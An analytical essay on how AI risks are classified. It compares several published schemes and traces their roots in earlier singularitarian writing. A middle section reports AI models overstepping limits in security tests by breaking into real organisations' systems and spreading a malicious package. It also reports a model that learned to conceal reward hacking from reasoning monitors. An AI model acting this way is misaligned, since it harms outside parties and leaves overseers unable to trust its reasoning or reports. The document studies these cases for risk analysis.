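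The weak point is the assumption that people would not stop this in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse. People who see their jobs disappearing may organise against AI, and the mere expectation of very powerful machines could set off major conflict before they arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. (A bank run is itself a good example of structural harm, since each customer has a sensible reason to hurry.)

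Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that resistance will become harder. A strike has little force if machines can replace the strikers, and a government with automated security forces need not worry that its soldiers will refuse orders. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because people would have to resist while others still needed their labour. Jedlička relies on historical analogies that he describes as mainly heuristic, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how fast people would lose influence. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would at least show whether that loss had begun.

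### Can someone always be blamed?

A defender of the older categories can reply that structures do not act. Someone switched off the brake in Uber's car, and someone would give the order to launch the missiles. Jedlička quotes the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Turchin and Denkenberger took a similar view of most accidents when they recommended concentrating on the main contributor.

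The reply is correct about causes. Whether it helps someone prevent the harm depends on what would have happened if that person had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose nearly the same test, calling a risk structural when changing one agent's behaviour would barely reduce it. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

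In the Uber case, leaving the emergency brake enabled would probably have saved the victim, so tracing the decision to disable it identifies something to change. But if the pressure on the engineers remained, they might have cut safety measures somewhere else. A firm rule about brakes would deal with the first problem, and legal liability for the company might deal with both.

Turchin and Denkenberger's example of a hundred companies is clearer. Each company has a separate 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 63.4 per cent. Investigators could afterwards trace a disaster to one company and rightly blame it. But nobody knows beforehand which company that will be, and persuading any one of them to stop lowers the chance only to 63.0 per cent. A rule that halved the risk of each company's experiment would lower it to 39.4 per cent.

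In a race, changing one decision may achieve even less. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage, and an adversary could say the same. Tracing the weapons to either government's decision would show whom to criticise, but a government that gave them up alone might fall behind.

Still, it is worth looking for culprits even when a harm is structural. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That can be too generous, because some people help build the structure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have an incentive to resist regulation, and that the tobacco industry spent decades influencing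 governments and public attitudes. If a company has lobbied against a safety rule that would have bound all its competitors, tracing the harm to that company does show what to change.

A legislature can then pass the rule within one country, but no authority can impose one between countries, so governments have to change their behaviour together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of success are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both required governments to agree on the problem and find a way to check that the others kept their word.

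## Can the categories be applied consistently?

Arguments about a scheme's categories matter less if people cannot agree on how to use them. In the largest trial of any of the three schemes, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted Yampolskiy's table to sort 1,725 risks taken from 74 documents. They first posted the work, *The AI Risk Repository*, in 2024, and the journal *Patterns* published it in 2026.

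Researchers built the AI Risk Repository as a shared reference because writers on AI risk often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A systematic search found 17,288 articles, which the researchers narrowed to 43 documents that each proposed a classification of AI risks. Later suggestions from experts added another 31. The researchers copied the categories and subcategories of risk from each document in its original wording.

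### Repairing an existing scheme

The team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers repair a published scheme instead of inventing a new one. It has five steps:

1. Collect the published frameworks and extract the risks they contain.
2. Choose the existing framework that best suits the purpose.
3. Sort a sample of the risks into its categories.
4. Look for common themes among the risks that do not fit, and change the categories or definitions to make room for them.
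5. Sort another sample with the revised version, and repeat until the categories stop changing.

Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's table because it was simple, comprehensive and highly cited. With 116 citations, it ranked fifth among the papers they had identified. They also thought it defined its categories well enough, although their supplement notes that Yampolskiy never defined deployment.

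The method is quicker than building categories from nothing, but the starting scheme influences what the researchers look for. Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by what made it dangerous and when, and the repository's causal categories still cover roughly the same things. If the team had started from Turchin and Denkenberger's matrix, they might have recorded how powerful each AI was. Neither that paper nor Barrett and Baum's is among the 74 documents, so the repository can't be used to judge how well their categories would have worked.

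The team built a separate scheme for types of harm, starting from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. The new scheme has seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, divided into 24 subdomains.

### Three rounds of changes

Before sorting anything, the team split Yampolskiy's causes into two variables. One recorded whether the cause was internal or external to the AI, and the other whether it was intentional, unintentional or environmental. In this first version, the team coded both of his "independently" cells as internal and unintentional. That coding fits poorly with an AI that plans a treacherous turn, since planning is intentional.

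In the first round, three of the authors sorted a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of it. In practice they had mostly been recording who acted, so they renamed the variable "actor" and changed its main options to AI and human. They had used "environmental" only when nobody acted, so they moved it from intent to actor.

Two of the authors carried out the second round and found that most of the clearly described risks involved either an AI or a human, and arose either before or after deployment. They therefore gave each variable two main options and put everything else under "other". This removed the environment as a separate category, so a risk caused by a cosmic ray would now fall under "other", along with any risk whose author had not made clear who was responsible.

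In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone isn't called an actor. The team changed the word to "entity". They also rewrote the definitions of intent after two coders found them too vague.

The final version has 27 possible combinations, compared with Yampolskiy's eight cells. It also separates an AI's deliberate actions from its inadvertent ones, which Yampolskiy grouped in a single column for internal causes.

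The team defined deployment as the point when end users, not just developers, are using a product. Under this definition, Yampolskiy's example of an unsafe AI that escapes from a laboratory would no longer count as post-deployment, because such an AI has no end users.

The definition does not specify whether to date the risk from the hospital's scheduling software by the bug or by the first cancelled operation. The team classified each risk as its author presented it, so "Programmers may leave bugs in the code" would probably count as pre-deployment and "the software may fail in use" as post-deployment, even if both described the same bug.

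### What the percentages count

The team managed to code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86 per cent. Of the rest, 136 descriptions gave too little information and 87 did not describe a risk as the team defined it. The coded risks divided as follows:

| Variable | Main options | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected when pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
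| Timing: when the risk occurs | Pre-deployment 13%, post-deployment 62% | 25% |

The most common combination was intentional human action after deployment (18 per cent of the risks), such as someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. The second most common was unintentional harm by an AI after deployment (14 per cent), such as a chatbot giving false information.

These percentages reflect what authors wrote about. Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure how likely or serious the risks are. If one author lists "cyberattacks" as a single risk and another divides bias into ten subcategories, bias counts ten times as much as cyberattacks, even if both authors think cyberattacks are more dangerous. Some authors also count more than once. Three of the 74 documents, for instance, have the same lead author and describe similar taxonomies of harm from language models.

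Intentional human action before deployment, which includes the deliberate design of evil AI, accounted for only 2 per cent of the risks. This low share may support Yampolskiy's complaint that other researchers had paid such AI too little attention, and it is not evidence against his view that such AI is the most important problem.

The 35 per cent for intentional risks includes risks that involve no malice. A risk is intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal may belong to the AI. The team classified 52 per cent of the risks from AIs with goals that conflict with human ones as intentional. A paperclip maximizer that knowingly turns people into paperclips would presumably count as intentional. Yampolskiy would put the same machine under "by mistake", because its designers gave it the wrong goal. Both choices are reasonable, because Yampolskiy is classifying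 how the AI became dangerous rather than what it does.

In the supplement's table of combinations, those that avoid "other" add up to about half of the coded risks, or a little over 700 of the original 1,725. The remaining coded risks had at least one variable that was unclear, mixed or outside the main options. This is partly because people write vaguely about risk, but it also means that the clear-cut categories, which are closest to Yampolskiy's, could fully describe less than half of the material.

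Some subjects were much harder to classify than others. The team rated 89 per cent of the risks from disinformation and surveillance as intentional and none as unintentional. For the concentration of power, the split was 35 per cent intentional, 33 per cent unintentional and 31 per cent other. The original documents may explain the concentration of power differently, or they may describe different risks under one heading. The coders could also have been inconsistent, which the percentages alone cannot rule out.

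### Would outsiders agree?

Only one person coded each risk, though the coders discussed some cases with the team. Two people independently checked a sample of articles when deciding which to include, and they agreed on 21 of 23. But it is much easier to agree that an article contains a classification of risks than to agree on who caused a risk and whether anyone intended it.

Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks, and they recommend a test with coders from outside the team. Outside coders would probably agree less than the team would, because they would have only the written definitions, while the team had also spent three rounds discussing what the words meant.

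Such a test would have to allow for luck. If two coders chose the timing of each risk at random, but in the published proportions, they would agree on 0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25², or about 46 per cent of the risks. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 80 per cent of the timings (an invented figure), kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. If they agreed 80 per cent of the time on each of the three variables, and their disagreements were independent, they would match on all three for only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the risks.

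The "other" option could also make agreement look higher than it is. One coder might choose it because a cosmic ray is neither a human nor an AI, and another because the sentence was unclear. Their answers would count as agreement even though they had understood the risk differently.

### Claude models in real systems

Two cases from 2026 show where careful readers might disagree. In the first, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which the models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They were also told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were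 running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic has itself classified these events in two ways. When it disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them "closer to operational failures" because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September and now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue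 its task.

The company changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The right category depends on which cause a reader considers most important:

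| Main cause | Yampolskiy | Turchin and Denkenberger | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests were open to the internet | By mistake | Human error | Human, unintentional |
| Testers ran the models without safeguards | By mistake, or on purpose | "Rational" risk-taking | Human, unintentional |
| The model dismissed signs that its targets were real | By mistake, or independently | AI's goals conflict with human values, or AI error | AI, intentional or unintentional |

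Anthropic's change of mind makes little difference in Yampolskiy's table, because misconfiguring a test and training a model badly are both mistakes by people. But the first calls for better network security and the second for better training. Turchin and Denkenberger's columns do separate the two explanations, as does the repository's entity variable.

Yampolskiy's "independently" column requires that a system modify itself, which these models did not do. A reader might still prefer that column because nobody told the models to attack outsiders. Another reader might choose "environment" because the fault lay in the models' surroundings, although a person had set them up.

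The incidents are also hard to classify by timing. Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, so the incidents were pre-deployment under Slattery and colleagues' definition. But Yampolskiy counted the escaped laboratory AI as post-deployment, and these models also affected the outside world.

Turchin and Denkenberger would exclude the incidents because nothing close to the end of civilization happened. It is also hard to choose a row of their matrix for the models in the incidents, as it is for other leading models of 2026. The models in the incidents reached the internet, like the "hidden" AI, but they were still running on the company's own systems and did not try to conceal what they did.

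Turchin and Denkenberger's advice to look for the main contributor does not resolve the disagreement about columns either. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests properly, which suggests the main contributor was human error. It also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, which suggests it was the model. Barrett and Baum's diagram avoids this choice because it can join a failure of containment and a failure of goals with an AND.

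Another incident gives some support to blaming the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not have been the cause. But Anthropic had not yet analysed that incident in the same way when it published its September assessment.

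The four incidents may not belong in one category. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. That resembles the misunderstood commands in Yampolskiy's cell d. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. An unnamed research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. A reader who classified the incidents separately would keep these differences but get a different count from one who treated "the Claude incidents" as a single case.

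### A penalty on written reasoning

The second case concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google used a penalty to discourage this during a training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the penalty accidentally also covered the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

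Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's longer safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end.

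If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number also grew by 26 per cent, the shortcuts it took silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, and someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was disappearing.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, references to hacking remained about as frequent as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused them to disappear in the penalized run, but the quoted comparison does not show that it caused the extra shortcuts.

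Most readers would probably put this case in Yampolskiy's cell c (by mistake, before deployment). It is about as clear an example as one could find, since it involves a design error, no malice and no users, but readers could still disagree on two grounds.

One question is whether the case belongs in the table at all. The model was small and experimental, and it endangered nobody. The penalty also did not cause the shortcuts, since the model was already taking some silently. Its clearest effect was to make them harder to notice. Yampolskiy's categories cover what makes an AI dangerous, not what hides the danger. In Barrett and Baum's terms, the penalty weakened containment.

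The classification also depends on how much weight a reader gives to what the model learned. Turchin and Denkenberger would probably call the penalty human error by programmers, but a reader more worried about the silence might see a small precursor of the treacherous turn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the run in its chapter on loss of control, which suggests the company was considering where such behaviour might lead as well as how this example began.

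The classification would also change if a developer did the same thing deliberately. A company might penalise suspicious words to make its model's reasoning look cleaner to customers. The effect on the model could be identical, and the company would still not have wanted a dangerous AI. Yampolskiy would have to choose between "on purpose", which describes the penalty, and "by mistake", which describes the result.

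Both cases also make it harder to judge an AI's intent, which the repository's coders have to do. The obvious evidence is the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first relied on it and later regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic also found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Google's run shows that training can make this evidence even less reliable. Two readers of the same transcript may therefore agree on everything the model did and wrote but disagree on whether to call it intentional.

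### Several codes for each failure

Scott and Yampolskiy had proposed in 2019 giving each failure a set of codes instead of a single cell. The codes cover the four grades of human intent, the six stages of a product's life, the consequences of the failure, and how hard it would have been to prevent. Consequences may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may affect individuals, corporations or communities. Prevention is rated from trivial to impossible.

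Scott and Yampolskiy developed their scheme after reviewing two older classifications of computer risks. One was a 1989 tree of ways to misuse computers, in which a single misuse could belong to several branches. They called it "a system of descriptors rather than a taxonomy". That description also fits their own scheme, because they often give a failure several codes of the same type. For example, they describe the 2010 stock market crash as both accidental and malicious because trading programs were unprepared for orders that someone had placed to manipulate the market.

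The scheme suits the Claude incidents well. A coder could record that the consequences were financial and affected corporations, that someone should have foreseen the open connection, and that faults entered during both development and testing. The coder would record the change in Anthropic's explanation by adding "development" to "testing". The coder would not have to decide what Mythos 5 believed, because the scheme grades only human intent.

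Agreeing on preventability would still be difficult, because isolating a test from the internet may be trivial while training a model not to reason in a biased way may be very hard. Google's case raises a different problem. Under the scheme, a failure should have consequences, and this one had hardly any outside the experiment.

Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their judgments of intent and preventability involve "subjective variability", and their examples show this. They grade facial recognition that failed to see black people as negligent and blame a lack of training data. They attribute bias in hiring and criminal sentencing software to much the same cause, but grade it as accidental, meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. They also describe a typing error in a computer game as both accidental and trivially preventable, but it is not obvious how an unforeseeable error could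 have been trivial to prevent.

A later guide, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), uses a very similar scheme but replaces Scott and Yampolskiy's grade "intentional" with "innocuous". This change would lead coders to classify some cases differently. For example, a company that deliberately tracks its customers' movements is acting intentionally, but few of those customers would call the tracking innocuous.

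The guide also reviews the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and finds some malicious intent in eight. In six, the malice came from people, including users who taught chatbots hate speech and someone who stole cryptocurrency. In the other two, the guide suggests the AI itself could be seen as malicious. One involved a video game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players. Scott and Yampolskiy grade only human intent, so their rule would presumably exclude both and reduce the malicious share from 8.7 to 6.5 per cent.

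## What the schemes added to earlier singularitarian writing

Slattery and colleagues could correct a published classification, whereas Yampolskiy in 2015 described his paper as, to the best of his knowledge, the first attempt to classify the pathways to malevolent AI systematically. But members of the singularitarian community had been listing ways for AI to go wrong since at least 2003, and he cited some of them. How much the classifiers added depends on what the earlier lists contained and how they were organised.

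### A dice table and two kinds of failure

The oldest of these lists is a joke, the "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" that Yudkowsky (2003) sent to the SL4 mailing list in *HUMOR*. It imitates the tables in some role-playing games, where a player who fails very badly at a task rolls dice to look up the resulting disaster. Its 28 entries are numbered 3 to 30, the possible totals of three ten-sided dice. Entries include an AI that takes every spoken request literally and grants it, and one that holds a fair lottery to choose one person as ruler of the world.

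The numbers determine only the odds of each disaster and do not group the disasters by cause or severity. The most likely totals are 16 and 17, which each come up 7.5 per cent of the time. The AI explodes on a 16, and on a 17 it announces that tiny machines will spread through the whole Earth within seven minutes, after which nothing seems to happen.

The game's rules, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Humor*, are more systematic than the table and give players separate skills for building AI, seed AI and Friendly AI. A player who builds a seed AI without the Friendly AI skill normally destroys the world, as does one who has the skill but fails in the ordinary way. Only an especially bad failure leads to the table. Barrett and Baum later included two of the same conditions in their fault tree, which requires both that someone creates a seed AI and that human attempts to give it safe goals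 fail.

Yudkowsky treated the subject seriously in a draft chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He knew of no major works on the subject to cite. He spent much of the chapter warning against errors in reasoning about AI, such as assuming that a superintelligence would do something merely because it could. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary forecaster who expects city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make them.

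Yudkowsky also divided the failures of people trying to build a friendly AI into two "informal fuzzy categories". In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so they would not help anyone even if they succeeded. His example is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system the programmer admires, and leaves the AI unable to reconsider if that system makes people miserable.

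In a technical failure, the program does not work the way its makers think. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned from 100 photographs, sorted 100 new ones perfectly, and then did no better than chance in the Army's own tests. The photographs of tanks were from cloudy days and those of empty forest were from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

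The smile maximizer was also first described as a technical failure. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making them value it. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smiling face. A weak AI would seem to work because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with tiny pictures instead. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal.

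### Lists from 2014 and 2015

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed what he called malignant failure modes, ways a project to build a superintelligence could end in existential catastrophe. *Malignant AI failure mode* lists his three types. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. In infrastructure profusion, it turns large parts of the accessible universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. Mind crime is the mistreatment of simulated minds.

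*Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) summarised this part of the book for an online reading group. Even an AI whose only goal was to make ten paperclips might build without limit, because it could always become a little more certain that there were ten.

Bostrom sorted these failures by what the AI does rather than by how it came to do it. An AI that covers the Earth with machinery falls into the same category whether a saboteur or a careless programmer gave it the goal.

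Mind crime had a clear predecessor in the dice table. In entry 22, everyone the AI imagines while learning about people is a real person who dies when the AI stops imagining them. A thousand times more people die this way than have ever lived. The entry includes the line "Aside from that, everything worked fine." One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* noticed the connection and considered the entry a qualified success, because the benefits of a friendly AI would far outweigh even these deaths.

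Another reader suggested five categories for breaking the topic down systematically. They included "design by fools", in which people ask for something clearly harmful, and "value drift", in which changes to the AI's code stop it from doing what people asked. The list was only a sketch in a comment thread, but it sorted failures partly by cause. The reading group met about a year before Yampolskiy's paper appeared.

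Also in December 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey, which classifies responses to the danger rather than the danger itself. Its three groups are measures for society to take, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AI safe from within. They also briefly describe two ways the danger could arise. People might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer replace the machines, or the machines might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. They mention that owners could use such machines to seize power, but concentrate on machines that do harm even though their owners mean well.

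Turchin presented his map of AI failures at a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015 and posted it online in July. He grouped the failures by whether they happen before the AI begins to improve itself, while it is breaking out of confinement, or after it has taken over the world. He added a group for failures in which a ruling AI halts. Turchin called the map a draft and hoped for additions, since publishing his earlier maps had almost doubled the information in them.

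### Who borrowed from whom

In the copy of his post on the IEET website, Turchin writes that most of the ideas came from Yudkowsky's chapter, Bostrom's book, Ben Goertzel's blog and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, and that "some are mine". Yudkowsky had thanked Bostrom and Goertzel for comments on his chapter, so three of these sources were already linked.

From Goertzel, Turchin took the argument that Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy named the "sordid stumble" two years later.

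The Russian blog inspired the idea of halting. The blogger reasoned that an AI that keeps improving can complete any task in a finite time, and will then stop. Turchin recognized that many goals take forever, but thought the AI might find a way to ensure that they would still be met after it stopped. He also mentioned Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which hostile AIs cease all visible activity about ten years after they appear. Turchin did not think halting would threaten humanity's existence if the AI's goals were properly formulated. A reader replied that it could if the AI controlled all the robots, and Turchin and Denkenberger later made much the same point about robots left without supervision.

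Yampolskiy cited the map six times, once in his abstract and five times in the body of his paper. The citations in the body support these dangers:

- an AI builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal;
- it kills people to protect itself, prevent rival AIs or simplify its model of the world;
- its need for resources harms all life on Earth;
- its internal modules fight over different sub-goals;
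- AIs go to war with one another.

He also cited Turchin's article on 55 ways AI could wipe out humanity and an earlier LessWrong post by Turchin on alien signals.

Yampolskiy defended his claim to be first by saying that Turchin had reviewed the undesirable behaviour AIs might show at different stages, whereas he himself was classifying how AIs became dangerous. The distinction is fair, and Turchin later described his own classification as one of external behaviour rather than internal failures. But it supports Yampolskiy's claim only for the columns of his table. The rows sort by timing, and Turchin had already sorted AI failures by stage, although his were stages in the growth of AI rather than in the life of a product.

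Turchin and Denkenberger developed the map into their 2018 paper. The paper's abstract repeats the map's description of the stages almost word for word, but the map is not among the references. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Yudkowsky's chapter eleven times and credit him for seed AI and the jailed and hidden levels. They credit Bostrom for the treacherous turn and the singleton. The galactic level draws on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale of civilizations. They say their new element is a separate stage for young AI.

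Barrett and Baum also took the structure of their model from published literature. Many of the measures they listed for reducing the risk came from a work Yampolskiy had written with Sotala, and they had commented on a draft of Yampolskiy's own paper. Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy and Baum for "their interesting ideas in this article", which suggests that the two contributed more than corrections.

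Turchin belonged to the singularitarian community, and Yampolskiy had written with a MIRI researcher. The academic schemes and singularitarian writing were therefore partly the work of the same people, writing for different readers.

### New ideas or a new arrangement?

Some of the evidence that the classifiers mostly rearranged known ideas comes from their own papers. Turchin and Denkenberger promise "a comprehensive list of previously identified risks" as well as some new ones. Yampolskiy describes his work as surveying and classifying, and he cites other people's work for many of his examples.

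Rearranging ideas can also lose part of them. In Turchin and Denkenberger's version of the smile maximizer, the makers tell the AI to count smiles, whereas in Yudkowsky's they never ask for smiles as such, which makes the mistake much harder to foresee.

Yampolskiy's cell h includes an AI that removes its own friendliness. Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had answered a closely related argument as a case of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. He argued that an AI that can rewrite its goals does not necessarily want to. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Yampolskiy does not mention this reply, so a reader who relied on his list would not learn that anyone had disputed the danger.

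However, almost all of the earlier lists are about people who mean well, and so leave out deliberate harm. The player in Yudkowsky's game reaches the table by trying to build a Friendly AI, and in his chapter Yudkowsky writes that destruction by mistake is especially worrying because few people would destroy the world deliberately. The reading group did consider malice, but through a passage by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought there were more pressing worries. He wrote that an evil genius would need a taste for mass murder, a talent for invention, loyal and competent accomplices, and a lot of luck.

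Yampolskiy gave deliberate harm its own column and argued that it was the most important problem. This was a change from earlier singularitarian writing, though the idea already existed elsewhere. He quotes the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 2014 that it is easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human in sight. He also cites a 2001 paper on "artificial evil" by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

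The schemes also defined their categories more clearly. Yudkowsky warned that his two kinds of failure could occur together and that the border between them was thin. His dice table had no rule about what belonged in it, so nobody could object that a case did not belong. Yampolskiy's headings were definite enough for a critic to show that the AI enforcing Sharia law is in the wrong cell, and for Slattery and colleagues to test them on a sample of risks and change the headings that did not work.

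Academic publication also made the ideas easier to find and cite, though it did not add to them. A researcher searching journals in 2018 could find Turchin and Denkenberger's article, but would probably have missed a chart on a blog or a joke in a mailing-list archive.

There is therefore a good case that Yampolskiy's columns added something new. That case is harder to make for Turchin and Denkenberger, who are often credited with drawing attention to narrow AI and to conflict between AIs, because Turchin's earlier map already included both. The emphasis did change. In 2015 Turchin thought an AI was unlikely to cause human extinction before it began to improve itself. In 2018 he and Denkenberger found it "especially worrying" that others were neglecting viruses with narrow AI.

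### Did the grid reveal new risks?

Turchin and Denkenberger make the stronger claim that their matrix "helps to identify several new risks which are typically overlooked". A grid can do this if someone notices an empty cell and asks what might belong there. Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements, including gallium. But people can also fill a grid with risks they thought of in some other way.

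The 2015 map sorted failures by stage but not by agency, so anything already on the map cannot have come from the full grid. Some of the ideas are much older. Yudkowsky considered how to design a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). According to the wiki article *Creating Friendly AI*, one of his proposed safeguards becomes necessary once an AI can form the concept of a philosophical crisis and recognise that such a crisis would have bad effects.

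The table covers the main risks that Turchin and Denkenberger call new, novel, underexplored or ignored. Still earlier statements may exist.

| Risk | Earliest related statement found | What the grid did |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses with narrow AI | Yampolskiy in 2012, on an "Artificially Intelligent Virus" | Held it, but required less intelligence |
| Bioterrorists using narrow AI | Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2014, on AGI and advanced weapons in general | Possibly produced it |
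| Young AI that kills people for safety, to stop rivals or to simplify its world model | Turchin's map in 2015, as Yampolskiy cites it | Held it, and tied it to a stage |
| War between AIs | Turchin's map in 2015, as Yampolskiy cites it | Held it, in the singleton's row |
| War between two benevolent AIs | None before Turchin and Denkenberger's own work | Gave it no cell of its own |
| A ruling AI that stops | Vinge's novel in 1992 | Held it |
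| An AI that halts over a philosophical problem | Yudkowsky in 2001, on philosophical crises | Held it |

The row on young AI is the most awkward for Turchin and Denkenberger, because they call the AI's three reasons for killing everyone "novel routes" when Yampolskiy had already given the same three in a single sentence in 2015, with a reference to Turchin's map. The routes may well have been Turchin's own idea, but they were no longer new in 2018.

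Bioterrorism is the risk most likely to have come from the grid itself, because it is in the cell that combines narrow AI with human terror. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a biohacker who uses narrow AI to work out the most dangerous genomes and then starts several pandemics at once. But they had written a paper on simultaneous pandemics with Brian Green in 2017, and the idea could just as easily have come from that. The concern was still current in 2026, when the risk modellers at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were working on biological weapons among other dangers.

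War between two benevolent AIs seems to be the most original item, and it depends the least on the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss it in a chapter on the failures of benevolent AI, while the table has only a cold war between two unspecified AIs. They also never went through the 54 blank cells to ask what might fill them, which would have been the most likely way to find something new with the grid.

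This evidence counts much more against their claim that the risks were "new" than against their milder claim that other researchers had "underexplored" them. A risk could appear as an entry in a joke or a line on a chart and still be neglected. Such brief mentions are even to be expected for the "orphaned" risks that Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to rescue, which people had once mentioned and then stopped discussing.

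### Which scheme people used

Yampolskiy's table has been the most widely used. Slattery and colleagues found 116 citations of it and based their causal categories on it. Otjacques applied it to company algorithms, Carlson took pathways from it for a list of safeguards, and Aliman and colleagues adapted it for two types of risk. Slattery and colleagues ranked citations only for the papers they identified, so their ranking cannot show how the other two schemes compare.

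Turchin and Denkenberger's paper is surprisingly absent from that review, given that its title contains the words "classification", "risks" and "artificial intelligence". Either the search missed it or the reviewers rejected it, and it was not added when experts later suggested more documents. Chin listed it as an earlier attempt but did not reuse its columns. Carlson used Turchin's 2015 map, so the blog version served that purpose as well as a journal article would have.

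The review also omits Barrett and Baum's model. This omission is easier to understand, because a fault tree for one kind of catastrophe is not obviously a classification of AI risks, though Turchin and Denkenberger mention it among earlier classifications. Barrett and Baum themselves, with Yampolskiy, made the fullest use of the model when they put numbers on the views of Bostrom and Goertzel.

Yampolskiy's table came first and takes a minute to learn, advantages that are unrelated to the quality of its ideas. To use Turchin and Denkenberger's matrix, a reader has to rate an AI's power on an eight-level scale, and Barrett and Baum's model requires probabilities that nobody knows.

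People also reused only part of Yampolskiy's table, mainly the questions of who or what caused a danger, whether anyone intended it, and when it arose. Slattery and colleagues dropped the environment as a separate category, and Otjacques had trouble finding any use for alien signals. Anyone who has investigated an ordinary software failure would recognize the questions, while many of the stranger examples came from singularitarian writing. Yampolskiy's influence seems to have come mainly from the part of his scheme that drew least on that writing.

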